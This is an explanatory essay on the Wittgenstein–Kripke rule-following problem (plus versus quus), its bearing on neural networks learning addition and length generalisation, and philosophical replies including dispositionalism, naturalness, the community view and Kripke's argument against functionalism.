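# Rule-following and the quus problem when AI models extrapolate beyond their training range

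## The quus problem and extrapolation beyond the training range

Rule-following is the philosophical problem of how a person who has seen only finitely many examples of a rule, such as addition, can be following that rule and no other. A close parallel arises in machine learning when a neural network learns addition from a finite set of examples. Many other functions also fit those examples, so perfect accuracy on short sums does not establish how the network will handle longer ones.

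The best-known illustration comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to write the natural numbers at the order "+1" and every second number at the order "+2", and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the +2 series beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil thought this was what he was meant to do, and he may even point to the series and say that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because his continuation is consistent with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

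Saul Kripke turned the example into an argument in his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he offered it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and thought that Wittgenstein might not have approved of the wording. Kripke imagines a speaker who has only ever added numbers below 57 and who now meets 68 + 57. The speaker answers 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because in all those earlier sums the speaker used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

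x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Sum | Plus gives | Quus gives | Has the speaker done it before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 | yes |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 | yes |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | no |

Every sum in the speaker's past belongs with the upper rows, where the two functions agree. Quus is strange but well defined, as the lecture notes *Kripkenstein* explain, and people could have decided to use the plus sign for it. The number 57 is only a stand-in, so it doesn't matter that, as the same notes point out, everyone in the lecture room has added much larger numbers. A speaker can have added only finitely many numbers, so there will always be some number they have not yet reached, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) observes, and the sceptic can make quus diverge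 from plus there.

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125 but disputes that the speaker's word "plus" stood for the function that gives 125. She also allows the speaker a perfect memory and access to every fact about the speaker's own mind and behaviour. Kripke calls her hypothesis, that the speaker meant quus, wild and no doubt false. But he holds that if it is false, some fact about the speaker must make it false, and he cannot find one. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reduces the argument to two premises: no fact about me determines that my "+" means addition and not quaddition, and without such a fact it is not true that I mean addition. The conclusion extends from past to present use and from "plus" to every other word, and Kripke himself found it intolerable. Most replies attack the first premise.

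### Training a network and testing it on longer sums

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A trainer can teach it addition from examples, without programming in the rule for carrying digits. Given a problem as text, such as "372 + 158 =", the network computes a probability for each symbol that might come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the correct answer, 530, and computes the loss, a number that is large when the correct symbols got low probabilities. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss and repeats the process with more problems.

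Let f be the function that the trainer wants the network to learn, and let x₁, …, x_N be the problems in the training set. The loss is an average over those problems:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(F_θ(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))

Here F_θ is the network with parameters θ, and ℓ measures the error on one problem. Let g be any alternative rule that equals the intended rule f on all the training problems but differs from it somewhere else. Replacing f with g changes no term in the sum. Two trainers, one wanting f and the other wanting g, would therefore end up with the same network if they used the same examples in the same order and the same starting parameters. The examples fit both rules equally well, so the choice between them depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learner to one function rather than others that fit the same examples.

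The training range is the span of inputs that the training examples cover. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained several language models on 50,000 sums each, using numbers of 1 to n digits, with n between 6 and 30 depending on the model. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, so at n = 20 nearly every sum in a test drawn from the same range is new to the model. A model that passes such a test has done more than memorise, but it may still have learned a function that matches addition up to 20 digits and gives different answers at 21.

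To find out, testers use out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those in training and in this field mostly inputs beyond the training range. A network shows length generalisation if it answers correctly on inputs longer than any in its training data. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes the test for addition, which is to train on sums up to a fixed length and then test on longer ones. Barman and colleagues tested their models on 2,000 sums within the training range, 2,000 that were one or two digits longer and 2,000 that were three or four digits longer. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) tested further beyond the training range. They trained on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested at 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 60.

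The scoring matters as much as the lengths. Kuo and colleagues use exact match, which counts an answer as right only if all of it is right. For 1011 + 0110, their network must produce 10001 followed by the marker that ends the answer. Barman and colleagues also use exact match. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) instead reports the share of correct symbols, and supplies the correct earlier digits each time the network has to produce the next one, so that an early mistake cannot affect later digits. The two kinds of score can differ widely. A network that gets each digit right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole 60-digit answer right only about 55 per cent of the time. But exact match does not distinguish between kinds of error. If the right answer is 125, it marks 124 and 5 as equally wrong, although 124 looks like a slip in adding and 5 looks like quus.

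Some scores also give the network help it would not have in use. Kuo and colleagues studied looped transformers, a variant of the network design behind large language models in which the same block of operations runs repeatedly before the network gives an answer. For their main score, the tester, who knows the correct answer, picks the number of repetitions that gives the best result. This score therefore measures whether the correct answer appeared at any stage. A separate score uses a stopping rule set without knowledge of the correct answer, to measure whether the network would have given it.

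Tests on random sums can miss failures on long carries, because random sums seldom contain them. In binary, a carry passes through a column when exactly one of the two digits there is 1. This happens half the time, so a carry entering a given column will continue through twenty columns about once in a million tries. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, recall the Neural GPU, a network from 2015 that could add random binary numbers a hundred times longer than its training examples. Later testers found that it failed on long carries and on highly regular inputs. Papazov and colleagues therefore required their own networks to score perfectly on random pairs and on every pair of numbers made by repeating a single digit.

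### The network beside Kripke's speaker

The training sums correspond to the speaker's past sums in Kripke's example, and the longest length in training corresponds to 57. Barman and colleagues draw much the same comparison, and add that success on a finite set of longer sums does not establish that the model has acquired the rule either. If a network adds correctly at every tested length up to 60 digits, the test rules out functions that differ from addition on those sums, but not functions that first differ at 61 digits. Kripke's sceptic can likewise always move the break above the largest number a speaker has added. The same is true of any longer test. Papazov and colleagues trained small networks on step-by-step records of sums with at most three digits, and the networks still added correctly at 5,000 digits, the longest length tested. The researchers needed a proof to say anything about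 longer sums.

One set of past sums can lead to different continuations in trained models as well as in philosophers' examples. Kuo and colleagues trained the same kind of looped transformer several times. The runs did about equally well below 20 digits, but some kept adding correctly far beyond that length while others broke down soon after it.

The network's case differs from the speaker's in two respects. First, Kripke has to stipulate that all the facts about the speaker's past and mind are available, whereas the engineers who train a network can actually keep every training example and read every parameter, though they may not understand what a parameter does. Second, Kripke's speaker believes she meant something by "plus", and the sceptic challenges her to say what made that true. With a network, the trainer decides what the intended rule is, and philosophers disagree about whether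 the network means anything at all.

### Meaning, evidence and prediction

Discussions of these cases tend to run three questions together:

- The question of meaning: what makes it the case that a person or system means one rule and not another?
- The question of evidence: how could an observer tell which rule it is?
- The question of prediction: what will the person or system do on the next input?

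Kripke's sceptic asks what fact settles what the speaker meant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sceptic is not worried that the speaker has miscalculated or forgotten something, and the speaker may cite any kind of fact in reply. If no fact settles what the speaker meant, there was never anything for the speaker to remember or for an observer to discover. Kripke requires the fact both to pick out plus and to show why the speaker is justified in answering 125. A reliable forecast that the speaker will say 125 does not meet the second requirement, because it leaves open whether she ought to say it.

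Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, describes how the traditional reading of the pupil's case moves from a question about evidence to one about meaning. On this reading, the fact that a stretch of the series fits many rules threatens, by itself, only our knowledge of which rule somebody else is following, and the teacher may feel sure of the rule he had in mind. But Wittgenstein then asks whether the teacher, in giving the order, also meant the pupil to write 1868 after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on without end. The teacher looks back and finds no such thoughts, so he is no better placed with his own rule than with the pupil's. Ginsborg rejects this reading of Wittgenstein, and also holds that Kripke's version of the argument cannot do without doubts about knowledge. *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* disagrees with Ginsborg about Kripke and defends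 the standard view, on which these doubts are a dispensable device for an argument about what facts there are.

Tests of length generalisation help predict what a network will output, at least for inputs like those in the test. They also provide evidence about which function it computes. A network that fails at 21 digits does not compute addition for all numbers, although the failure alone does not show which function it does compute, or whether "function" is the right word for what may be an accumulation of slips. But even a perfect prediction of what someone will write can leave open what they meant. An observer who could simulate every nerve cell of Wittgenstein's pupil would know beforehand that he would write 1004 after 1000, and might still wonder whether he had misunderstood the order or had understood it and made a mistake.

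Given this separation, Kripke's argument does not imply that a model will fail on longer inputs. Barman and colleagues write that a model which has learned only regularities tied to its training range will collapse on such inputs "as the plus/quus problem predicts". But the sceptic's challenge applies equally to a speaker who gets every sum right for a lifetime, a speaker who answers 5, and a network that never fails a test. The collapse that Barman and colleagues measured is good evidence about what their models compute beyond the training range, but neither it nor the 5,000-digit sums are evidence for or against the sceptic's position.

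### Hume's doubt and Goodman's "grue"

The sceptic's problem resembles an older one about induction. David Hume asked what entitles anyone to infer the future from the past. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* quotes Kripke's own account of the difference, which is that Hume questions the causal and inductive links between past and future, while Wittgenstein questions the link between what someone meant in the past and what they do now. Even if someone answered Hume by proving that the future will resemble the past, the speaker could be certain of going on as before and still not know whether that meant answering 125 or 5.

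A network's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so the parameters that processed a 20-digit sum will also process a 21-digit one. An engineer can be as confident of this as of anything about a computer, but it does not settle whether the network was adding on the shorter sums or computing a function that matches addition only up to a certain length.

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some set time and blue afterwards. It first raises Hume's problem of induction, because all the green grass seen before that time supports the prediction that grass will be grue just as well as the prediction that it will be green. As *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993) recounts, Kripke saw that the word could also raise a question about meaning, namely what rules out that a speaker meant grue by "green" all along. If she did, she should call the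 sky "green" once that time has passed.

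## Philosophical accounts of what makes a person follow one rule

Most people's first answer to Kripke's sceptic is that they learned a method. They write the numbers in columns, add from the right and carry, which gives 125 for 68 + 57. Sider lists this method among the candidate answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the sceptic can reinterpret a general instruction just as she reinterpreted "plus". The speaker has carried only finitely many times, so by "carry" he may have meant an operation that changes once a number reaches 57. If he adds an instruction for understanding "carry", the sceptic can reinterpret the words in that too. Philosophers have therefore looked for something other than instructions, and the candidate they have discussed most is what the speaker would do if asked.

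### Dispositions and column addition

A disposition is what a person or thing would do in given circumstances. A fragile glass would break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. According to dispositionalism, a speaker means plus if she is disposed to answer questions of the form "x + y" with the sum. This account handles the original example, because she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57. The obvious way to test whether she has this disposition is to ask her more sums.

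Kripke thought the dispositional theory failed for three reasons. The first is the finitude problem. Some numbers are so long that a speaker would die before taking them in, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus to match plus on every pair she could manage and to give 5 for all others. Her dispositions then fit both functions. The second, the error problem, is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who systematically fails to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions fix what he means, then he means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. The third is that a disposition concerns what a speaker will answer, not what she should answer. This objection leads to the requirement of guidance, discussed below.

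Simon Blackburn replied to the finitude problem by arguing that ordinary dispositions are not finite. A glass could break at infinitely many places and times, and it is fragile enough to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, the answer a speaker would accept for an enormous sum is the one she would reach by repeating her usual procedures often enough. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would have the same structure on Alpha Centauri, whereas a speaker might need a brain the size of the universe to take in the largest numbers. Her behavior with such a brain would reveal little about her current dispositions. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with it, but nobody would credit her with the potential to win the world championship. Blackburn's appeal to procedures raises another difficulty, because using a procedure is already following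 a rule, which is what he set out to explain.

Jared Warren's version, published in 2020, does not rely on the giant brain. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) explains it using column addition. A speaker asked for 2 + 3 answers directly, so she has a simple disposition. If asked for 1,091 + 2,906, she would work through the columns to reach 3,997, which makes her disposition complex. If the numbers had too many columns to finish in a lifetime, she would never reach an answer. Warren holds that she still has a composite disposition, because she is disposed to take each step and the steps together would produce the sum.

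The steps are few. Number the columns from the right, and fill out the shorter number with zeros. In column i, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits and cᵢ the carry, which is 0 in the first column and 0 or 1 after that. The speaker writes a digit sᵢ and takes a carry to the next column:

sᵢ = the last digit of aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

To add 68 and 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1. She then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1, writes 2 and carries 1 again, and the last carry becomes the leading digit of 125. Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, so there are only 200 different steps, and an examiner could check them all. These steps, together with a disposition to move one column to the left and do the same again, determine an output for numbers of any length. Guardo imagines an adder so slow that he would die before reaching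 the fourteenth column of 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825. The adder is still disposed to add the 1 and the 3 in that column.

This makes the quus interpretation somewhat harder to defend. None of the 200 steps depends on how long the numbers are or on whether either has reached 57, so someone who computed quus would need an extra step to check their size. But repeating the steps from column to column is not one of the 200. A speaker has moved to the next column only a limited number of times, and a sceptic can suggest that she is disposed to stop and write 5 after the trillionth move. Warren needs her to be disposed to continue from every column. In a mortal speaker, that disposition competes with others, including the disposition to wither and decay within a certain number of years, an example Guardo mentions from an earlier debate.

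Warren deals with errors by counting only dispositions that are general, stable and exercised in normal situations. A disposition is general if the speaker gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind, and stable if she gets the same answer when she checks. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside her interferes with her thinking. These conditions exclude the mistakes people make when drunk or exhausted. But Smith leaves out the carry even when he is sober, and does so again when he checks, so by Warren's conditions his habit seems to reflect a different meaning. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie a word's meaning to a single disposition, and that theories based on all of a speaker's dispositions can do better. On a view like his, it could matter that Smith, given two piles of nineteen pebbles, would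 count 38 and be puzzled.

Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, object that Warren cannot describe normal conditions without assuming what he wants to prove. Suppose that Jones, sober and rested, steadily answers with the sum. She may mean plus and be right each time, or mean one of infinitely many other functions and be steadily wrong. Warren needs conditions under which her answers are correct, and Miller and Sultanescu do not see how he can get them except by adding that Jones means plus. A defender can reply that on Warren's theory, Jones's meaning plus consists in her disposition, so it is impossible for her to have that disposition and mean something else, even though the supposition contains no contradiction. In the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Miller and Sultanescu answer that they are asking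 on what grounds Warren picks out these conditions as the ones that fix meaning.

Guardo bases an argument on that demand. A speaker may have both a disposition to answer 125 when sober and a disposition to answer 5 under LSD. Both belong to her as she actually is, so something must explain why only the sober one determines what "+" means. The explanation can't be that the sober answer is right, because it is right only if "+" means plus. Appealing to ideal conditions does not help much either. If these include an enlarged brain, they no longer concern the actual speaker, just as a diamond cup is not fragile because it would break after someone had turned it into glass. If they include only a very long life and a supply of paper and pencils, some speakers will still make mistakes that they never correct. In Guardo's view, Warren has shown only that people are not hopelessly wrong about their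 own words if correct use is use under Warren's conditions.

Sober answers are clearly better evidence of what a speaker has learned than drunken ones. Guardo doesn't dispute this, but asks why sober answers should also be the standard of correctness. His later *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* proposes giving up such standards, even though they are what Kripke wanted a dispositional account to explain. It instead treats meaning as agreement between speakers' dispositions or, for a speaker on her own, as the stability of her dispositions over time.

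### Naturalness

David Lewis (1983) thought the naive reply to the sceptic was correct. On this reply, adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, quadding them is doing something different, and the speaker has no intention of treating large numbers differently. Lewis argued that the reply requires a theory on which some properties and functions are more natural than others, meaning that they match the world's own structure more closely. Electric charge and spherical shape are highly natural. Plus is less natural, and quus is less natural still, "worse by a disjunction", because its definition joins two different cases. Lewis also held that people mean whatever the best interpretation of their behaviour assigns to them, and that interpretations are better when they assign more natural meanings. On this account, if a speaker's dispositions don't extend far enough to distinguish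 the two functions, she means plus.

One worry is that plus may seem simpler only because people have a short word for it. Imagine a language whose basic arithmetical words are "quus" and "sulp", where

x sulp y = 5, if x and y are both below 57

x sulp y = x + y, otherwise

Its speakers would define plus as the function that gives x quus y when both numbers are below 57 and x sulp y otherwise. In their language, plus is the function that joins two cases. Lewis would answer that naturalness does not depend on anyone's vocabulary. Boghossian, however, sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both the properties in laws of nature and mathematical functions. Without one, people can rank functions only by their own sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and the sceptic had already called that sense into question. (Formal measures of simplicity in learning theory raise a related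 question about the choice of language.)

James Shaw (2023) openly relies on a human standard. He holds that "+" means addition because addition is the most regular and uniform continuation, in the everyday sense of those words, of people's clearly good uses of it. This avoids Lewis's metaphysics. However, Wittgenstein's pupil, who wrote 1004 after 1000, also believed that he was continuing in the same way, so Shaw has to rely on the shared judgement of people who would not continue as the pupil did.

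Accounts that appeal to naturalness also have difficulty explaining self-knowledge. A speaker who is asked for 68 + 57 knows immediately, without comparing the naturalness of various functions, that 125 fits what she meant by "+". She has an authority about her own meaning that she lacks about the structure of the world.

On Lewis's account, an examiner would list the functions that fit a person's answers and dispositions, then choose the most natural one. If she answered 5 to 68 + 57, the examiner would not conclude that she meant plus, unless there was reason to treat the answer as a mistake. But when functions differ only for numbers too large for anyone to add, naturalness alone decides between them, and no further observation of her could overturn the choice.

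### A primitive sense of correctness

An automaton could have every disposition that Warren describes. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), Hannah Ginsborg tries to say what else people have when they answer with understanding. On her account, a speaker means plus if she is disposed to say 125 and, in saying it, takes this to be the appropriate response given how she has used the word before. The attitude is primitive because it does not depend on her already grasping a rule, or even believing that there is one. A child who has never heard the phrase "add two" can feel that 10 belongs after 2, 4, 6, 8.

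In *Rule-Following II*, Reiland (2024) explains that the disposition is supposed to determine which rule the speaker follows, while the attitude is supposed to make her response more than a blind reaction. The pupil who writes 1004 presumably has the attitude too, so it cannot by itself distinguish him from someone who adds 2. The disposition must do that, which raises the finitude and error problems. Ginsborg appeals to ideal conditions, but Miller objects, much as he and Sultanescu did against Warren, that nobody can specify these conditions correctly without mentioning what the speaker means.

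Other critics apply the sceptic's argument to the attitude of taking an answer to be correct. To take an answer to be "quorrect" is to take it to be correct until some time t and not correct afterwards. These critics ask what makes it the case that the speaker takes 125 to be correct rather than quorrect. Ginsborg responds that the concept of correctness is a special case that can't be reinterpreted in this way. Reiland thinks that she needs to say more, and suggests that she might treat the concept as innate and explain how it evolved. Without such an explanation, her response exempts correctness from an argument that applies to all other concepts.

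Deliberate misuse is also a problem for Ginsborg's view. Reiland describes someone who sees what she takes to be a table and calls it an artwork in order to deceive. She is not exercising her disposition to say "artwork" of artworks, and she doesn't take her use of the word to be correct, but the word keeps its meaning. Similarly, a pupil who answers 5 as a joke still means plus. Reiland concludes that Ginsborg's view suits conceptual thought and continuing a series better than it suits language use.

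An examiner applying the account would ask a child to continue a series, then watch whether she treats 1002 as fitting what came before and whether she objects if somebody else writes 1004. These reactions are good evidence of her attitude because observers already believe that children have such attitudes. They would be weaker evidence in an automaton, since a programmer could make it print "that fits" after every answer.

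### The community

In his own response, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke stops looking for a fact that makes the sceptic's hypothesis false and asks instead when people may say that Jones means addition by "+". They may say so when his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and when his wrong answers are not often bizarre (such as 5 for 68 + 57) but seem to come from the same procedure as theirs. Talk of meaning is useful because it helps people tell whom they can rely on. A customer who wants five apples would rather deal with a grocer whose inclinations match her own than with one who might suddenly start following a quus-like rule.

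Kripke calls this a sceptical solution because it grants the sceptic her main point. The solution differs from the claim, also on Sider's list, that Jones means plus because other people have already added 68 and 57. The sceptic can answer that claim by moving the point where quus diverges from plus beyond any numbers the community has added.

Critics led by Boghossian argue that the solution needs the facts it gives up. "Say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with yours" is itself a rule for using a sentence, and the sceptic can ask what makes it the rule we follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with a composer called Glenn and his sentence "Let's write a fugue!". The correct use of the sentence may be for planning fugues, or it may be for planning fugues until a certain date and novels from then on. If no fact about Glenn or his community excludes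 the second possibility, the sentence has no definite use, and the same holds for sentences about what Jones means.

George Wilson replies on Kripke's behalf that the sceptic has refuted only one picture of meaning, in which a speaker first singles out a property and thereby fixes all later correct uses of a word. On his view, facts about meaning can survive if use settles them over time. Miller answers that the sceptic's challenge applies to Wilson's facts as well. This objection is hard to meet because, at any time, a word has been used only finitely many times.

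In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit thinks the sceptical solution turns "following a rule" into a term of approval for people whose habits match their group's. He gives correction a larger role. People who act together and teach one another will sometimes classify the same thing differently and recognise that at least one of them is wrong. Each can therefore try to classify it correctly, rather than only act on an inclination. Kripke's version implies testing Jones by giving him easy sums, comparing his answers with other people's, and looking at the kind of mistakes he makes. On Pettit's version, the examiner would also look at how Jones responds when somebody disagrees with him.

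### Guidance and Boghossian's regress

Kripke requires a rule to direct and justify the follower's action from her own point of view, which philosophers call guidance. A disposition may cause her to say 125 without giving her any reason to. Facts about naturalness don't give her a reason either, since she has no access to them when she adds. Commentators disagree about how strong a "should" Kripke had in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, he said in a 2021 seminar that he had meant only that the speaker should answer 125 if she wants to do a certain thing, such as keep to what she meant.

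Reiland argues that it is fair to demand an explanation of guidance from an account of what words mean, but not from an account of mental content. People normally use a word with its meaning intentionally, so an account of meaning has to make sense of their being guided. An account of mental content has to explain what makes a thought about one property rather than another. Reiland uses Kripke's example of a "tabair", which is any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower or any chair that is. The account has to explain what makes someone's thought about a table a thought that it is a table and not a tabair. Reiland says there may be no guidance to explain here, because intentional action already requires a mind that represents things, so the mind's most basic representing cannot itself be an intentional action.

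Dispositionalism and Lewis's view fail to provide guidance as theories of what words mean. That objection does not apply to them as theories of mental content, but dispositionalism still faces the finitude and error problems, and Lewis still has to defend naturalness. Boghossian argued in 1989 that scepticism about words and scepticism about thoughts are either both right or both wrong, but Reiland notes that Boghossian has since changed his view. On this reading, much of the older dispute about Kripke arose because people were answering different questions.

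Where guidance does apply, Boghossian has found a difficulty in it that has nothing to do with quus. Take someone who has adopted the rule of answering every e-mail as soon as it arrives. To apply it she seems to need three steps:

1. If I have just received an e-mail, I am to answer it immediately.
2. This is an e-mail that I have just received.
3. So I am to answer it immediately.

Going from "if C, do A" and "C" to "do A" is an inference, and Boghossian holds that to infer is to follow a rule. To apply that rule, a person must recognise that her two premises fall under it and draw the conclusion, which takes another inference and another rule. The same regress threatens a child who knows she must carry when a column comes to ten or more and sees that this column comes to fifteen. If applying a rule requires inference, and inference requires following a rule, no one can begin to do either.

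Boghossian considers whether accepting a rule might be something other than an intentional state (a state with content, such as an intention). He finds no good substitute, because dispositions do not give the follower reasons, and unconscious mechanisms bring back the finitude and error problems. He ends by suggesting that rule-following is primitive and needs no inference. Miller agrees that it needs no inference, but he explains this by training in a practice, which takes people straight from the rule to the action. Reiland finds this unsatisfactory because the first two steps in the e-mail example seem to support the third, not merely cause it. He prefers to explore Crispin Wright's idea that a person can infer without following a rule of inference. It does seem excessive to suppose that everyone who draws a conclusion consults a rule of logic.

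Miller goes further and treats Jones's intention to add, and not to quadd, as a basic fact about him. Kripke had called an appeal to such a primitive state desperate because it leaves the state mysterious. This account also gives an examiner little to check, since it does not specify what else must be true of a person who has the intention.

Whichever solution is best, being guided by a rule cannot mean consulting a formula at every step, and a person who fails to state one may still be following the rule. Pettit describes a less demanding form of guidance, which he calls standby control. A cowboy riding behind his herd controls it even when he does nothing, provided he is ready to act if an animal strays. Someone who adds from habit has the same kind of control if an implausible result would make her stop and think. The answer 5 to 68 + 57 should make her do so, since it is smaller than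 either number. An examiner can test this by slipping such an answer into her work, seeing whether she notices, and asking her what is wrong with it.

For a person who has so far done only short sums, and done them correctly, the five accounts call for different tests:

| Account | What an examiner would check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions (Warren) | The 200 single-column steps and the move to the next column, sober and on rechecking | Why these dispositions set the standard of correctness |
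| Naturalness (Lewis) | Which functions fit the answers and dispositions, and which of them is most natural | Whose measure of naturalness to use |
| Primitive correctness (Ginsborg) | Whether she takes her continuation to fit what came before | Whether she takes it to be correct or "quorrect" |
| Community (Kripke) | Agreement with other people on easy sums, and the kind of mistakes she makes | Sums that nobody has done |
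| Guidance (Boghossian, Pettit) | Whether she notices an implausible answer and can give a reason for rejecting it | How a rule reaches a new case without a further inference |

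## Philosophical arguments about whether machines follow rules

Kripke held that machines raise the same sceptical problem as speakers, even though an engineer can open an adding machine and show how a carry passes from one column to the next. He sketched the argument in a long footnote to his 1982 book and developed it in a lecture at Kirchberg in Austria on 23 August 1984. The text of the lecture is in the Kripke Center's *Archive*. Burgess (2016) sets out the argument from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*.

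Kripke directed the lecture against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Functionalists often compare the mind to software. A mechanical adder carries a one by turning a gear, and an electronic adder does it with an electrical pulse, so carrying cannot be identical with either process. The version of functionalism closest to computing holds that a person who works out thirteen times fourteen in her head is multiplying because her brain is running a certain kind of program. Kripke asks what makes a program a multiplication program.

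### Nultiplication and the relativity of malfunction

Because a brain has limited storage, Kripke compares it to a finite automaton, an idealised machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine cannot run a program that multiplies any two numbers, and Kripke explained why, as well as how it can still add. To add column by column, it has to remember only whether the carry is 0 or 1, whereas multiplication needs a memory that grows with the numbers. Suppose that a machine with k states reads two numbers one column at a time from the right and writes one digit of the answer for each column. If it is given 10ⁿ × 10ⁿ, with n larger than k, then after reading the two 1s it meets only blanks and has to write n − 1 more zeros and then a 1. With only k states, it will repeat a state during these blanks before it gets to the 1. Since the input is still blank, it will then repeat the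 same steps and write zeros for ever.

So no bounded machine can multiply numbers of any length, but bounded machines can add them, and for addition the argument therefore has to start from the fact that machines break down.

A functionalist can reply that the right model for the brain is a Turing machine, which has unlimited storage. Kripke points out that a Turing machine is an abstract object, and that "Turing program" would be a better name for it. Any physical device that runs the program will malfunction now and then, and one day it will stop for good. Its actual outputs therefore never cover all pairs of numbers, and they fit other functions as well as they fit multiplication. Burgess calls one of these nultiplication:

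x nult y = x × y, if x and y are both below N

x nult y = 0, otherwise

He makes N a power of ten safely larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, so that nobody will ever meet a case where the two functions differ. N has to be much larger than that number, which has only about 80 digits, because encryption software routinely multiplies numbers with more than 600. But a sceptic can always choose an N with too many digits for any device to store, and can do the same for addition by replacing 57 with N in the definition of quus.

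Kripke argues against saying that a device multiplies because it would give the product if nothing went wrong. Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture. A device malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics does not describe what things are supposed to do. Physical facts can at most show that a device is malfunctioning if we consider it as an implementation of a particular program. Suppose a device receives two numbers above N and prints 0. The same currents in its wires count as a malfunction if we consider it a multiplier, but as correct operation if we consider it a nultiplier, which would have failed if it had printed the product.

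People seldom notice this relativity because the computers they use did not, in Kripke's phrase, just fall from the sky. Engineers built them to run particular programs. Nobody designed the brain, or if a god did, we don't know which program he intended. A functionalist therefore cannot explain what a person means by pointing to the program in her head, since which program it is depends on somebody's purposes. Appealing to engineers' intentions doesn't solve the problem for computers either, because engineers can intend a machine to multiply only if something makes it the case that they mean multiplication.

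### Buechner's circle and Stabler's reply

Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes a circularity in determining which function a physical machine computes. We have to idealise the machine's behaviour by setting its breakdowns aside, but we can identify the breakdowns only if we already know which function it computes. Suppose a calculator prints 0 for very large numbers and a technician blames an overheated chip. She can call the overheating a fault only because she takes the calculator for a multiplier, which requires her to discount what it prints when the chip overheats. If the calculator is instead a "nultiplier", which gives 0 for very large numbers, the overheating may be part of its normal operation.

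In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), Buechner extends Kripke's argument to the definition of a computer as a physical machine that performs physical computations. A step that counts as a breakdown in computing one function may be a normal step in computing another, and the possibilities multiply as a run gets longer. With one kind of breakdown, each step can go two ways, so a ten-step run can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses. With two kinds, it can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Buechner denies that the problem is only a lack of evidence that better instruments might one day supply. He also asks, without answering, which users are entitled to stipulate the function a computer computes, if users may do so, and what they need to know.

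In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) takes Kripke to say that we cannot defend, without circularity, the claim that a physical system realises a particular function with an infinite domain. Stabler argues that the usual account of physical computation needs only "a very minor and natural elaboration" to meet this objection.

A non-circular account has to describe normal operation without mentioning the function. A chip's data sheet seems to avoid the technician's circularity, because it gives a temperature range and a supply voltage that an inspector can check without knowing what the chip is for. It doesn't help with numbers too long for the device's memory, because the normal conditions would then have to include extra storage, which an engineer could connect to make either a multiplier or a nultiplier. A sceptic can also ask why behaviour at the recommended temperature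 should settle which function the chip computes, much as Guardo asked why only a speaker's sober answers should fix what she means. So the data sheet gives good grounds for predicting what the chip will do, but leaves part of Kripke's question open.

Burgess mentions another possible solution, following Lewis, that the device multiplies because multiplication is the more natural function, regardless of what anyone thinks. In the lecture, Kripke discussed only the related idea that multiplication is simpler. He objected that nobody had worked out the measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Burgess admits that his own response to Lewis's metaphysics is only an incredulous stare.

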